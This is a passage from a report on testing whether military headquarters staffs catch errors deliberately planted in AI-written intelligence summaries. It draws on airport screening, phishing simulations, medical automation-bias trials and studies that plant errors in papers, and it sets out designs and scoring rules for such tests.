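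Hofer and Schwaninger recommended a large library of representative threats of varying difficulty, and suggested that airports consider removing the easiest and hardest images. They also advised pooling results over several months before judging anyone. Half the images in the hold system were of harmless bags, which also made it possible to count false alarms properly.

### Fake scam emails

A phishing email impersonates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. Many organisations send their employees simulated ones, called lures, and record who clicks. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives advice.

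Click rates in phishing tests depend heavily on the lure. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system who received a lure a month for eight months. Only 1.8 per cent clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook account, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. If a company sent the vacation message in January and the password message in August, its click rate would fall by more than 90 per cent even if nobody had learned anything.

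The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a scale for rating in advance how hard a phishing email will be to spot. It combines the number of visible clues, such as spelling mistakes and strange links, with how well the email's story fits the recipient's normal work. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tried the scale on 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. Easy emails got clicks from 7.0 per cent of recipients, medium ones from 8.7 per cent and hard ones from 15.0 per cent. The ordering is useful, but the spread is much narrower than the one at the hospital, so the scale probably leaves out much of what makes people click.

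A low click rate does not show that most people caught the fake. At the financial firm, 10.4 per cent of employees clicked and 9.6 per cent reported the email as suspicious, so about 80 per cent or more did neither. Some of them may have spotted the scam and deleted it, but others may never have opened the email. If a catch requires a recorded action, fewer than 10 per cent of employees caught the email, although nearly 90 per cent didn't click. Similarly, an officer in a headquarters who ignores a false sentence may have recognised it as false or may not have read that page.

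### Do people get better?

Training people who fall for planted fakes has mostly not reduced their mistakes by much. The hospital study by Ho and colleagues is especially informative because it had a control group. Employees in this group who clicked on a lure saw only an error page, while those in four other groups saw different kinds of training. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven lures and fell for the eighth.

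One likely reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Rozema and Davis made the training compulsory and gave it before the lures, but it still had no significant effect. Of the trained employees, 10.5 per cent clicked, against 9.8 per cent of a small untrained group. Training may have helped with the hardest lures, but the same vendor supplied the lessons and the emails, so employees could have learned to recognise that vendor's emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees, which found that training pages shown after a click didn't help and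 could even make people more susceptible.

A more encouraging result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a lure had to finish a short course before returning to normal work, and the rate of successful lures halved within six months. But the study had no untrained group for comparison. The lures' success rates also ranged from 0 to 36 per cent, so a shift towards weaker ones could account for some of the decline. Compulsory courses after a mistake may work better than optional ones, but this study can't establish that.

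*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by some of the same researchers as the 15-month trial, helps explain why results differ. It found that training works mainly by periodically reminding employees of the threat, and that they rarely read the content. It also found that phishing is more a problem of attention than of knowledge, even for the most susceptible employees. If so, a programme could have some effect while it runs without teaching anyone a lasting skill.

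*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one lure clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for people who hadn't. Most of this difference reflects stable traits or working conditions that make some people more likely to click every time. But clicking and then seeing the training page also seems to have raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, although the page was meant to lower it.

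The increase was larger when the next lure used similar tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. It nearly vanished when the training page covered the emotions the lure had exploited and included a call to report suspicious emails. Yeng et al. (2026) primed hospital staff before a simulated attack. The primed staff seemed to click less, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that priming worked.

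Planting fakes therefore looks more useful for measuring people than for improving them, at least when the feedback is a web page that people close in seconds. A military exercise usually ends with a long discussion of what went wrong, which might teach more, but nobody has tested this with planted AI errors. The discussion would also have to avoid humiliating anyone. CREST's *Phishing your staff* warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting problems at all.

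### What carries over to a military staff

The lesson about difficulty applies almost unchanged to military exercises. A staff that catches 90 per cent of its plants may be excellent, or the plants may have been easy to spot. If one headquarters gets a wrong bridge name and another gets a wrong fuel estimate buried in a table, their catch rates aren't comparable. Test designers would need to rate the difficulty of their plants in advance, try them out on other officers, or give the same ones to every staff.

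Realism matters for the same reason as at the airport. Someone who edits a model's summary by hand might write the date in a different style or use a phrase the model never uses. Officers could then catch the plant by its style without checking any facts, which would inflate the catch rate. Plants also become less useful once they have been used, because officers talk to colleagues who are due to take the same exercise next month.

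A military exercise is too short to use the airport's numbers. At a rate of 2.9 per cent, a screener has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 fakes. At the same rate, a staff that reads 20 AI summaries a day in a five-day exercise would see about three. Designers could plant more, but reaching 100 per officer would require every officer to judge a false statement in every summary, which would turn the exercise into a proofreading test. Scoring individual officers is therefore mostly impractical, though pooling results from several staffs could still reveal something about staffs in general.

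Screeners and officers also make different kinds of decisions. A screener works alone, usually for about 20 minutes at a time, and everything needed to judge the bag is in the image. An officer may have to find and open a field report to discover that a sentence is false. So an officer may miss a fake because they chose not to check, whereas a screener usually misses one because they didn't see it. Phishing is closer to staff work in this respect, because a suspicious employee can also check with the supposed sender.

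Screeners learn straight away whether a threat was planted, and the next bag has nothing to do with the last one. Exercise control can't reveal a plant so easily. If it does so on the first morning, the whole headquarters will start hunting for others. If it waits until the end, a false statement may have shaped three days of planning.

Most importantly, a staff shares its work, so one person's catch can protect everyone. Rozema and Davis measured something similar by checking whether someone reported a lure before anyone clicked on it. This happened in 36 to 55 per cent of campaigns, depending on the training group, though there were only 33 campaigns in all. Half of the reports came within 21 minutes. An early report helps only if someone acts on it, for example by deleting the email from other people's inboxes. In a headquarters, someone would have to tell everyone who had copied the false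 sentence.

This group effect could make a staff much better at catching plants than its individual members. If ten officers each had a 20 per cent chance of noticing a plant, independently of the others, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one noticed it. Real officers aren't independent, and they may all assume that the analyst has already checked the summary. The true figure could be anywhere between 20 and 89 per cent, or lower if everyone leaves the checking to somebody else. Individual scores aren't enough to determine it, so a test has to measure the staff working together.

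## How is a planted-error test designed?

Designers have to decide what kinds of error to plant, where to get them, how to present them to the staff and what to compare the results with. They also have to make sure the staff could catch every error. Most of the guidance comes from trials with doctors and from tests of AI systems that review scientific papers.

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river at a town called Orre. Forty reports arrive overnight, and at 0600 a language model turns them into a one-page intelligence summary. The commander will sign the order at 1800.

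### Six kinds of plant

An invented reference is a citation of a document that doesn't exist, such as a patrol report with a plausible serial number. Anyone can catch it by trying to open the document, but people often don't try. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists checked a model's answers about their own papers. They noticed wrong and incomplete answers without help. A list of error types then seemed to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked, so giving officers such a list just before a test would probably inflate the catch rate.

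A planted error can be a wrong number or unit, such as a bridge limit of 70 tonnes when the engineers reported 40. To catch the bridge error, a reader needs the engineers' report or enough knowledge of local bridges to doubt the figure. Some unit errors are obvious, such as a river 80 kilometres wide, but miles in place of kilometres can easily go unnoticed.

A plant can also name the wrong unit or place, such as the enemy's 2nd Battalion instead of its 3rd. The sentence looks correct to anyone who doesn't have the current map or remember yesterday's summary.

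A false attribution credits a statement to the wrong source. For example, the summary might credit a captured lieutenant with a claim that came from an anonymous social media post. The claim may be plausible, so the reader has to open the interrogation report to catch the error. A reader with access to the source may still not check it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers and ran AI reviewers on them. One AI agent could download the cited papers but never did, and it caught 27 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics papers. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47 per cent. The gap disappeared for machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. An officer who knows the sector well might likewise catch a false attribution from memory.

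An unsupported inference is a conclusion that its source doesn't justify. For example, a patrol reports that it didn't search the roadside, and the AI summary states that the roadside is free of mines. To catch the error, a reader needs access to the patrol report and the judgement to see that it doesn't support the summary. These planted errors are hard to score because experts can disagree about how much a report implies.

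An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. An officer can notice an omission by reading the original reports or knowing what such a summary should cover.

Designers should include omissions as well as fabrications, and score the two separately. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 model-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found 84 major fabrications and 286 major omissions, so about three-quarters of the major errors were omissions.

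### Grading the plants

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The same rule works for a headquarters, where a planted error is major if it could change the commander's decision or the order.

Each planted error needs separate grades for how hard it is to spot and how much harm it could do. Zubeldia and colleagues used a single scale with three levels, subtle, clear and blatant. Their subtle errors included a typo and a small mismatch between two decimals, and their blatant ones included percentages that added up to more than 100. On that scale, the errors that are hardest to spot also tend to matter least, but in military planning a subtle error can easily be serious. Changing a bridge's load limit from 40 tonnes to 70 alters one digit and could lead a staff to send a 60-tonne tank across a bridge that can't hold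 it, while a badly misspelled village name is obvious and usually harmless.

Designers can grade an error's difficulty by the work needed to catch it. The reader may see the error on the page, need to open one other document, or have to combine information from several. Even then, Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their levels are comparable only within one type of error. A "subtle" wrong number may be much easier to catch than a "subtle" false attribution.

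### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives the most instructive account of creating planted errors. Litvak drew on existing checklists to list 62 types of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. Litvak then used Anthropic's model Claude to help insert ten errors into each of ten published papers, and gave the papers to AI reviewers.

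The first version of the test couldn't distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one because its errors were so basic that the AI models quickly found them. Getting the difficulty right took several more attempts, and Litvak found that it required deleting text as well as altering it. The deletions included a statistical step that one paper's method requires and, in another paper, the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

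In the final version, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

All of Litvak's reviewers were AI systems, so these figures don't estimate how many errors people would catch. People may find the same planted errors much harder or easier to spot, so designers who test them on a language model because it is quick and cheap could badly misjudge their difficulty. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scientific publishing, describes an experiment in which a medical journal sent altered papers to more than 600 human reviewers. Each paper contained nine major planted errors, and although the reviewers were experts whose task was to look for flaws, the average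 reviewer found about three or fewer.

Litvak also chose errors evenly across the types, without knowing how common each type is in real papers. A military test has the same problem if its designers plant two errors of each type. The overall catch rate would then apply to an invented mix of errors and could be far from the rate for the mix the model actually produces.

### Where to get the errors

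Designers can get realistic errors to plant by collecting errors the model makes on its own, but this is slow. They would run the model on the exercise documents before the event, have experts mark every unsupported statement, and reuse those statements. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, one sentence in 68 contained a fabrication and one in 155 contained a major one. At that rate, experts would have to check about 1,900 sentences to collect a dozen major fabrications. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which describes a test for error-detection software, gives similar reasons for making errors artificially: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, costly to label and different for every model.

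Collected errors aren't quite natural either. The experts can collect only the errors they notice, so they miss the best-hidden ones. A sentence taken from one summary may also seem out of place in another.

Editing by hand gives designers exact control over what is false, but slips in style can reveal a human editor, and the edits tend to leave the rest of the text inconsistent with the error. If the designer changes the bridge limit to 70 tonnes but a later paragraph still sends the tanks south to find a stronger bridge, an officer can catch the planted error without opening any reports. A model that had made the mistake itself might have written the rest of the summary to match.

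Having a model write the errors takes little effort and keeps the style consistent, but the model will produce only the kinds of error it is asked for. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) used this method for computer code, and its four categories of error left out some real mistakes, such as counts that are off by one. A designer who asks only for wrong names and numbers would miss negations, where the text gets wrong whether something was the case. Negations made up 30 per cent of the fabrications in the clinical notes.

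False text generated by a model can be convincing. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an experiment with ten participants in which professional threat hunters, who search for signs of hackers, judged generated fake intelligence true as often as real intelligence. Such text can therefore be planted in an exercise, but it may not be typical of the errors a model makes when nobody has asked it to deceive.

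Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a review of tests for error-detection software, that artificial errors can carry traces of the procedure that made them, so software that does well on them may do worse on natural errors. Officers might also do better on planted errors than on natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) provides some evidence against this concern. It drew up a list of error types for reviews of scientific papers and then found matching errors in real reviews written by people. But the researchers inspected passages selected by its software, which may have missed unfamiliar kinds of errors.

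A compromise is to make the model more likely to err without specifying the error. Belikova and Rykov describe a test that withholds the text a model needs to answer a question, so that the model fills the gap. Exercise control could withhold the engineers' report from the model, ask for the condition of the bridge, and keep the answer if it is false. These errors have the model's own style and logic. However, they will overrepresent mistakes caused by missing documents, and the model may just respond that it lacks the information.

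Natural errors also aren't evenly spread. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools answering questions about sets of documents, found that fabrications, such as invented quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym, tended to cluster. Planting one error per page makes scoring easier, but a staff faces a different checking problem when its model makes four errors on one page and none on the next ten.

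### Prepared pages or live edits

The simplest way to plant an error is to prepare the text in advance. Designers alter a model's summary before the exercise, then deliver it during the exercise as if the model had just written it. Every staff sees the same words, and experts have time to check each sentence. Medical teachers have also used prepared texts. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes five papers with ten deliberate errors each, matched to a curriculum for trainee doctors. The researchers chose papers from 2004 to 2007 because the trainees were unlikely to have read them. Designers who reuse an old exercise scenario similarly need to check that the staff are unlikely to have seen it.

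Prepared text can still test a realistic task. In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. But prepared text can't answer questions that staff officers may want to ask a chatbot.

The alternative is software that edits the model's answers before they reach the officer's screen. It might replace 40 with 70 whenever an answer gives the weight limit of the Orre bridge. Officers can work as they normally would, but the designers lose some control over who sees the error. The model may never mention the bridge to one staff and may describe it to another as "too weak for tanks", which the software wouldn't recognise. The software therefore has to record what each officer saw.

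Follow-up questions are the hardest part. Suppose the software has changed the model's figure for the bridge from 40 tonnes to 70, and an officer asks the model to confirm it. A chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation again each time it answers. If the software changed only the officer's screen, the model still receives 40 tonnes and will probably repeat it, which reveals the planted error. If the software also changed the stored conversation, the model receives 70 tonnes as its own earlier answer. It may repeat the false figure, or it may check it against the engineers' report and correct it.

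*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models notice changes to their own answers by altering an answer and observing how the model reacts without being asked about it. In the earlier studies it describes, researchers altered a model's written reasoning and then asked the model whether anyone had tampered with it. Models detected the tampering at only modest rates, and they tend to answer yes to such questions whether or not anything has changed. An officer who asks a model "Is this sentence wrong?" might therefore get a retraction of a true sentence.

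Natural errors don't follow one pattern either. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "ghost" hallucinations, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time, from "flickering" ones, where the wrong answer changes. How common each is depends on the model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which heart specialists found that a medical AI system corrected itself when they asked about a fabrication. Designers should find out how their own model responds to questions about its natural errors before deciding whether it should correct a planted error when asked about it. If the model always corrects planted errors at the first question but doesn't do the same for natural ones, the test will overstate how well questioning the model works as a check.

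Another option is to alter what the model reads. Exercise control gives the model a copy of the engineers' report with a false limit of 70 tonnes and leaves the correct report in the staff's shared folder. The model will then tend to give 70 tonnes consistently and in its own words, without anyone editing its answers live. If the tool links its claims to their sources, the link has to open the correct report. Otherwise an officer who checks the source will see the same false figure there.

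### Making the test fair

Designers can guarantee that there is evidence against a planted error by leaving the correct information elsewhere in the material. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this with scientific papers. In one example, the researchers changed a 2.25-fold increase in speed to 2.5-fold near the start of a paper and left the correct figure in the results. In a headquarters, designers also have to check that the right officer can reach the evidence. A colleague can test this by logging in with that officer's permissions and trying to find the evidence, such as an engineers' report, in the time the officer would have.

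Experts then need to confirm that each plant is wrong. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a careful procedure to plant errors in scientific papers. Software looked for suitable passages, and a model wrote the false versions and explained each error. Further checks removed edits that changed nothing, looked like typos or weren't actually errors. Nguyen and colleagues then examined 40 of the remaining plants by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. With that set, a perfect staff that caught every valid plant and accepted the other seven passages would score only 82.5 per cent. The doubtful cases mostly involved numbers and factual claims, which a military test would probably use most.

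Asgari and colleagues' method for labelling errors would also work for approving planted errors. Two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. For an exercise, two officers from the relevant specialism could read each passage alongside its sources without knowing which are plants. If they can't agree that a plant is wrong, the designers should drop it.

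A clean item should match its source and be true within the scenario, since a faithful summary can repeat a mistake in its source. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the unaltered papers were clean only in the sense that nobody had added an error. A complaint about one of them could therefore be justified, so the researchers had to judge each complaint individually.

### What to compare the staff with

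A full test would have three conditions: no AI, unaltered AI output, and AI output with planted errors. Comparing the last two shows how much the planted errors damage the plan. Hunter and colleagues outlined much the same design for a trial with medical students.

A trial with doctors has already used two of these groups. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether false advice harms doctors' diagnoses when they can choose whether to consult the AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases. One group got error-free ChatGPT suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate errors. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

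Only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Whole groups can still be compared fairly, but calculating a catch rate requires a record of which participants saw which outputs.

A test meant to choose between ways of checking should give every group the same planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases, three of them with false AI advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and, for each suggestion, a traffic-light rating based on three other models' evaluations. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial supports using the two aids together but can't show which one helped.

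A test can also compare each person's performance on correct and incorrect outputs, which removes differences in skill between groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. An exercise could also begin with a day of correct output, though its results would then apply to staffs that have reason to trust their tool.

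A headquarters can't plan the same river crossing twice as if it were new. Three staffs could instead work on three separate planning problems and take turns with each condition:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff A | No AI | AI without plants | AI with plants |
| Staff B | AI without plants | AI with plants | No AI |
| Staff C | AI with plants | No AI | AI without plants |

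Each of the three staffs works under every condition, and each problem appears once under every condition, so an unusually hard problem or an unusually good staff can't favour one condition. The problems have to be separate, because a false bridge limit planted in the first would otherwise distort the plans for the second. Nobody should reveal the planted errors until all the staffs have finished.

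Designers can also spread the planted errors across several copies of a document, which keeps the number in any one copy low. Zubeldia and colleagues had 12 errors for most papers, covering four types at three levels of severity. They made three altered copies of each paper and put one error of each type in each copy, so that every combination of type and severity appeared once. They found no measurable sign that a more blatant error in the same copy changed the chance of detecting the others. People may react differently, since an officer who finds one glaring mistake may well reread the whole page.

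With human staffs, rotation also helps show whether engineers are detecting the error or just distrust that kind of figure. One staff sees the false bridge limit and another sees the true one in the same sentence. If engineers challenge it equally often in both versions, their apparent catches reflect a general suspicion of bridge figures.

### One summary with three plants

For the crossing at Orre, the main statements in the altered 0600 summary might be these:

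1. The enemy's 3rd Brigade holds the east bank from Halden to Orre.
2. A drone counted 14 armoured vehicles in the woods north of Halden at 0210.
3. The road bridge at Orre can carry 70 tonnes.
4. Enemy guns near Kell fired at 2300 and have been silent since.
5. According to a captured lieutenant, the enemy's reserve battalion will not move before Thursday.
6. Most civilians have left Orre, but few have left Halden.

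The third and fifth statements are plants. The designers also deleted a sentence about an air-defence launcher on Hill 212. The other statements are clean items if two experts have confirmed them.

| Plant | Truth source | Expected catcher | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge limit of 70 tonnes | Engineers' report, 0340: the limit is 40 tonnes | Brigade engineer | 1000, when planners choose the crossing site |
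| Lieutenant's claim about the reserve | Interrogation report, 0420: the lieutenant knew nothing about the reserve. The claim came from an anonymous post | Intelligence officer who handles prisoner reports | 1300, when the commander hears the assessment of the enemy |
| Missing launcher on Hill 212 | Patrol report, 0150: a launcher has arrived on the hill | Aviation planner | 1500, when pilots receive their routes |

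All three plants are major. The first could send 60-tonne tanks onto a bridge that can't hold them, the second could persuade the commander to leave a flank thinly guarded, and the third could send helicopters past the launcher. They differ in how hard they are to catch. The engineer needs one figure from a short report, while the intelligence officer has to read a long interrogation to find out that the lieutenant never made the claim. The aviation planner has no false sentence to check, but should be asking anyway where the enemy's air defences are.

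Each deadline is the last moment before someone acts on the false information. If the engineer objects at 1400, the order may still be correct at 1800, but the planners will have spent four hours on the wrong crossing site. The expected catcher is the person whose access and workload the designers checked beforehand. Anyone else's catch should also count, because a tank officer who remembers a weight sign on the bridge protects the brigade just as well.

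Each planted error involves a different report and a different officer, so that catching one doesn't necessarily lead to catching the next. The catches still aren't fully independent, because an engineer who finds one error may warn everyone that the summary is unreliable. That is good staff work, but it makes the other two catches more likely. Designers who want to measure each error separately could put the three in summaries on different subjects. For a second staff, they could restore the correct bridge limit and the sentence about the launcher, and change the drone's count from 14 armoured vehicles to 41.

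## How are catches and delays measured?

The designers of the Orre test know which three errors they planted and when each starts to do damage, but they still need a rule for what counts as catching one. Suppose the brigade engineer reads at 0915 that the bridge can carry 70 tonnes and finds this odd, but says nothing. At 0940 the engineer opens the report that gives the true limit of 40 tonnes, and at 0955 corrects the engineers' own copy of the summary. The planners choose the crossing site at 1000, and the engineer doesn't tell them about the error until 1130. Depending on which of these moments counts as the catch, it came as early as 45 minutes before the planners' decision or as late as 90 minutes after it.

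### From doubt to correction

A catch can go through five stages: somebody sees the error, doubts it, checks it against a source, corrects it, and passes the correction to everyone who received the error. People sometimes skip a stage. For example, a tank officer who remembers the weight limit posted on a bridge doesn't need to check a source to correct a wrong figure.

Earlier research offers limited help with these stages. Bove (2002), who studied errors in air traffic management, found many schemes for classifying errors but very little knowledge of how people notice and recover from them.

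Seeing is the hardest stage to prove, because a log can show that the engineer had the page open but not that the engineer read the third sentence. Military testers have a similar problem measuring situation awareness, which is how well operators understand what is happening around them. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve it, yet testers have no single standard way to measure it. Exercise control could interrupt the engineer and ask what the bridge can carry, but the question might prompt the engineer to check.

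A workable rule is to define a catch as a recorded action by which someone identifies the planted output as wrong or sends it for checking, because doubt is easier to measure when there is a record of it. Under this rule, the engineer's private doubt at 0915 doesn't count. If the engineer opened the report at 0940 to check the limit, the catch dates from then. Otherwise, it dates from the correction at 0955.

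The choice of stage and deadline can change the result enormously. This invented example follows 24 plants through one exercise:

| Stage reached | Before someone acted on the plant | Before the order went out |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 22 | 23 |
| Doubted, with a record (a catch) | 10 | 15 |
| Checked against a source | 8 | 13 |
| Corrected | 7 | 12 |
| Correction passed to everyone | 3 | 8 |

The staff's catch rate is 62.5 per cent if the deadline is the release of the order, and 42 per cent if it is the moment someone acts on the planted output. The correction reached everyone before that moment in only 12.5 per cent of cases. All three figures come from the same staff on the same day, so designers should choose the main measure before the exercise, or they may be tempted to pick the most flattering one afterwards.

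A commander probably cares most about the bottom row, because a correction that stays in the engineers' copy doesn't protect the planners. Someone choosing a training course would want the whole table. This staff saw eight plants without doubting them, which suggests a problem with checking habits. It corrected another four without passing the corrections on, which a better distribution list might fix.

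### Whose catch is it?

Suppose five officers from three staff sections read the false bridge limit and only the tank officer questions it. The catch rate is one in five by officer, one in three by section, and 100% for the staff as a whole. The whole-staff rate matters most to the commander, but it doesn't show that the engineers missed an error in their own subject, or that the catch depended on one officer who may be off duty next time.

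Records for each section help explain the overall score. In *Team Skills Assessment*, Fowlkes, Dwyer and colleagues developed a way to keep such records while testing concepts for Crusader, a planned US Army howitzer. About 120 soldiers took part, and an observer in each of seven sections recorded how people responded to events such as intelligence reports and requests for artillery fire.

Fowlkes and colleagues then looked at where each weakness appeared. A weakness in one task across several sections suggested a problem with the task, while a weakness confined to one section suggested a problem with that section. The soldiers made poor use of available information sources across both tasks and sections, so the researchers concluded that the team had a general weakness. By the same reasoning, if every section misses the planted errors that can be caught only by opening another document,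 retraining just the engineer section would do little to fix the problem.

The Crusader scores for plotting fire missions fell during the exercise, probably because soldiers were moving to digital systems and no longer plotted by hand. An observer who watches only for a phone call from the engineer could similarly record a miss even though the engineer corrected the bridge limit in a chat window.

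### Logs, observers and interviews

Chat logs preserve the wording and time of a written doubt, and edit histories show when someone changed 70 to 40 and in whose copy. Neither records what officers say to each other across a table, so a test also needs observers in the room. But they struggle to follow information that passes over a network, as Fowlkes and colleagues pointed out when the Army was still starting to digitise its headquarters. *Joint Measurement Operations Controller (JMOC)*, which describes a US Army project, argues that combining observers' records with system data gives a more complete picture. The systems' clocks must be synchronised, or a correction may appear to come before the doubt that prompted it.

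Observers who have other duties can miss what they are supposed to record. Fowlkes, Lane and colleagues, in *Team Performance Measurement Issues in DIS-Based Training Environments*, cite an earlier exercise in which control staff had to flag events on a display while doing other jobs, and lost some of the data because of competing tasks and distractions. An exercise controller who is also playing the higher headquarters on the radio is therefore a poor choice to listen for the staff's doubts about a false bridge report.

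Interviews can explain actions that the logs only record, such as the engineer opening a report at 0940. Interviews are weaker evidence of doubts that left no trace. Once officers learn that the bridge limit was false, some may sincerely remember being suspicious even if they were not. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking about a mixture of true and false statements before anyone reveals which outputs were planted.

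Some cases need rules in advance:

- **Silent correction.** An officer changes 70 to 40 and tells nobody. This is a catch, timed from the edit, but the correction hasn't reached the people who still have the old figure.
- **Lucky deletion.** A briefer cuts the bridge sentence because the slide is full. The error has gone, but nobody recognised it, so this isn't a catch. Scorers should count it separately, because it isn't quite the same as a false statement that reaches the commander either.
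- **Blanket warning.** An officer tells everyone not to trust the summary. Counting this as a catch of every plant would mean also counting it as a false alarm on every clean item. A simpler rule is to require the officer to point to a particular statement.

If an officer deletes a whole sentence containing a planted error, the edit history may not show whether the officer noticed the error without reporting it or removed it by chance. An interview may be the only way to find out. Ideally, two people who don't know which statements were planted would score the records separately. If they often disagree, the scoring rules are too vague.

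### Fixing the right answers beforehand

Military psychologists have used a similar method to score teams since the 1990s. In 1994 Fowlkes, Lane, Salas and others published TARGETs, short for "targeted acceptable responses to generated events or tasks". The designers script an event that calls for a response from the team. Before the exercise, they use expert advice and published procedures to list the acceptable responses. During the exercise, the observer only has to record whether each response occurred, not judge whether the team did well.

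The original trial of six military aircrews found acceptable agreement between observers, and the scores separated crews with coordination training from those without it. Six crews is a small sample, and a cockpit is much easier to watch than a headquarters. *Performance measurement in distributed environments* (Dwyer, 1999) later reported two case studies of event-based measurement with Marine, Air Force and Army personnel in linked simulators across the United States.

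A larger study shows that reliability depends on what observers judge. Brannick, Prince and Salas (2002), in *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance*, had two instructors score videos of 45 helicopter crews flying a simulated mission. The instructors agreed well on specific actions, such as whether a crew kept out of icing conditions. But these items had low internal consistency, meaning that a crew that did well on one didn't reliably do well on the others. For broad qualities such as decision-making across the whole mission, the scores were internally consistent but the instructors disagreed. Ratings of how well a crew handled each event, such as the icing problem as a whole, had both good agreement and good consistency.

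This supports recording specific actions to calculate the catch rate in a planted-error test, and also rating how the staff handled each planted error. It also suggests caution about giving a staff a single mark for "critical thinking". However, the instructors had videos, while an observer in a headquarters may have only one chance to hear a remark.

McCluskey, Fowlkes and colleagues tried the approach on two US division artillery staffs in October 1997 and January 1998 (*Measurement of Command/Control Staff Performance in Tactical Training Environments*). The organisers planned each exercise to last 48 hours and put one observer in each of four sections. For a scripted report of contact with enemy tanks, for example, the observer in the operations section had a checklist of five responses, which included plotting the report on the map, telling the officer in charge and making sure that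 others received it. Observers marked each response as done, not done, not applicable or without an opportunity to happen.

A checklist for the false bridge limit could look much the same:

1. Someone questions the 70-tonne limit or checks it against the engineers' report.
2. Someone tells the planners before they choose the site at 1000.
3. The planners stop routing heavy tanks over the bridge.
4. Everyone who received the summary receives the correction.

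If the planners have already rejected the bridge for another reason, the third response does not apply, and such cases can badly distort a score. In the artillery exercises, about 31 per cent of the checklist entries were missing or not applicable, mostly because of confusion over unit movements that never took place. The fire-control section in the January exercise had 161 responses done, 61 not done and 432 missing or not applicable. McCluskey and colleagues define the score as the share of all checklist items done correctly, which would give this section 25 per cent. Leaving out the missing and inapplicable items gives 73 per cent.

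A plant that nobody opens can also be counted as a miss or left out. In the example with 24 plants, one was never opened, so the staff caught either 15 of the 24 delivered or 15 of the 23 that anyone saw. It makes sense to publish both figures, because the first measures how well the staff protects the order from false outputs and the second how well it judges what it reads.

The October staff's catch rate rose from about 35 per cent on the first day to 75 per cent on the third, while the January staff's stayed at around 65 per cent. If designers plant all the hard errors on the first day, they could mistake the staff's unfamiliarity with the exercise for difficulty in catching those errors. Spreading hard and easy errors across the days would reduce this risk.

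### Telling skill from suspicion

As with the airport screeners, a high catch rate can come from skill or from a readiness to flag outputs as false. Signal detection theory separates the two by using the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

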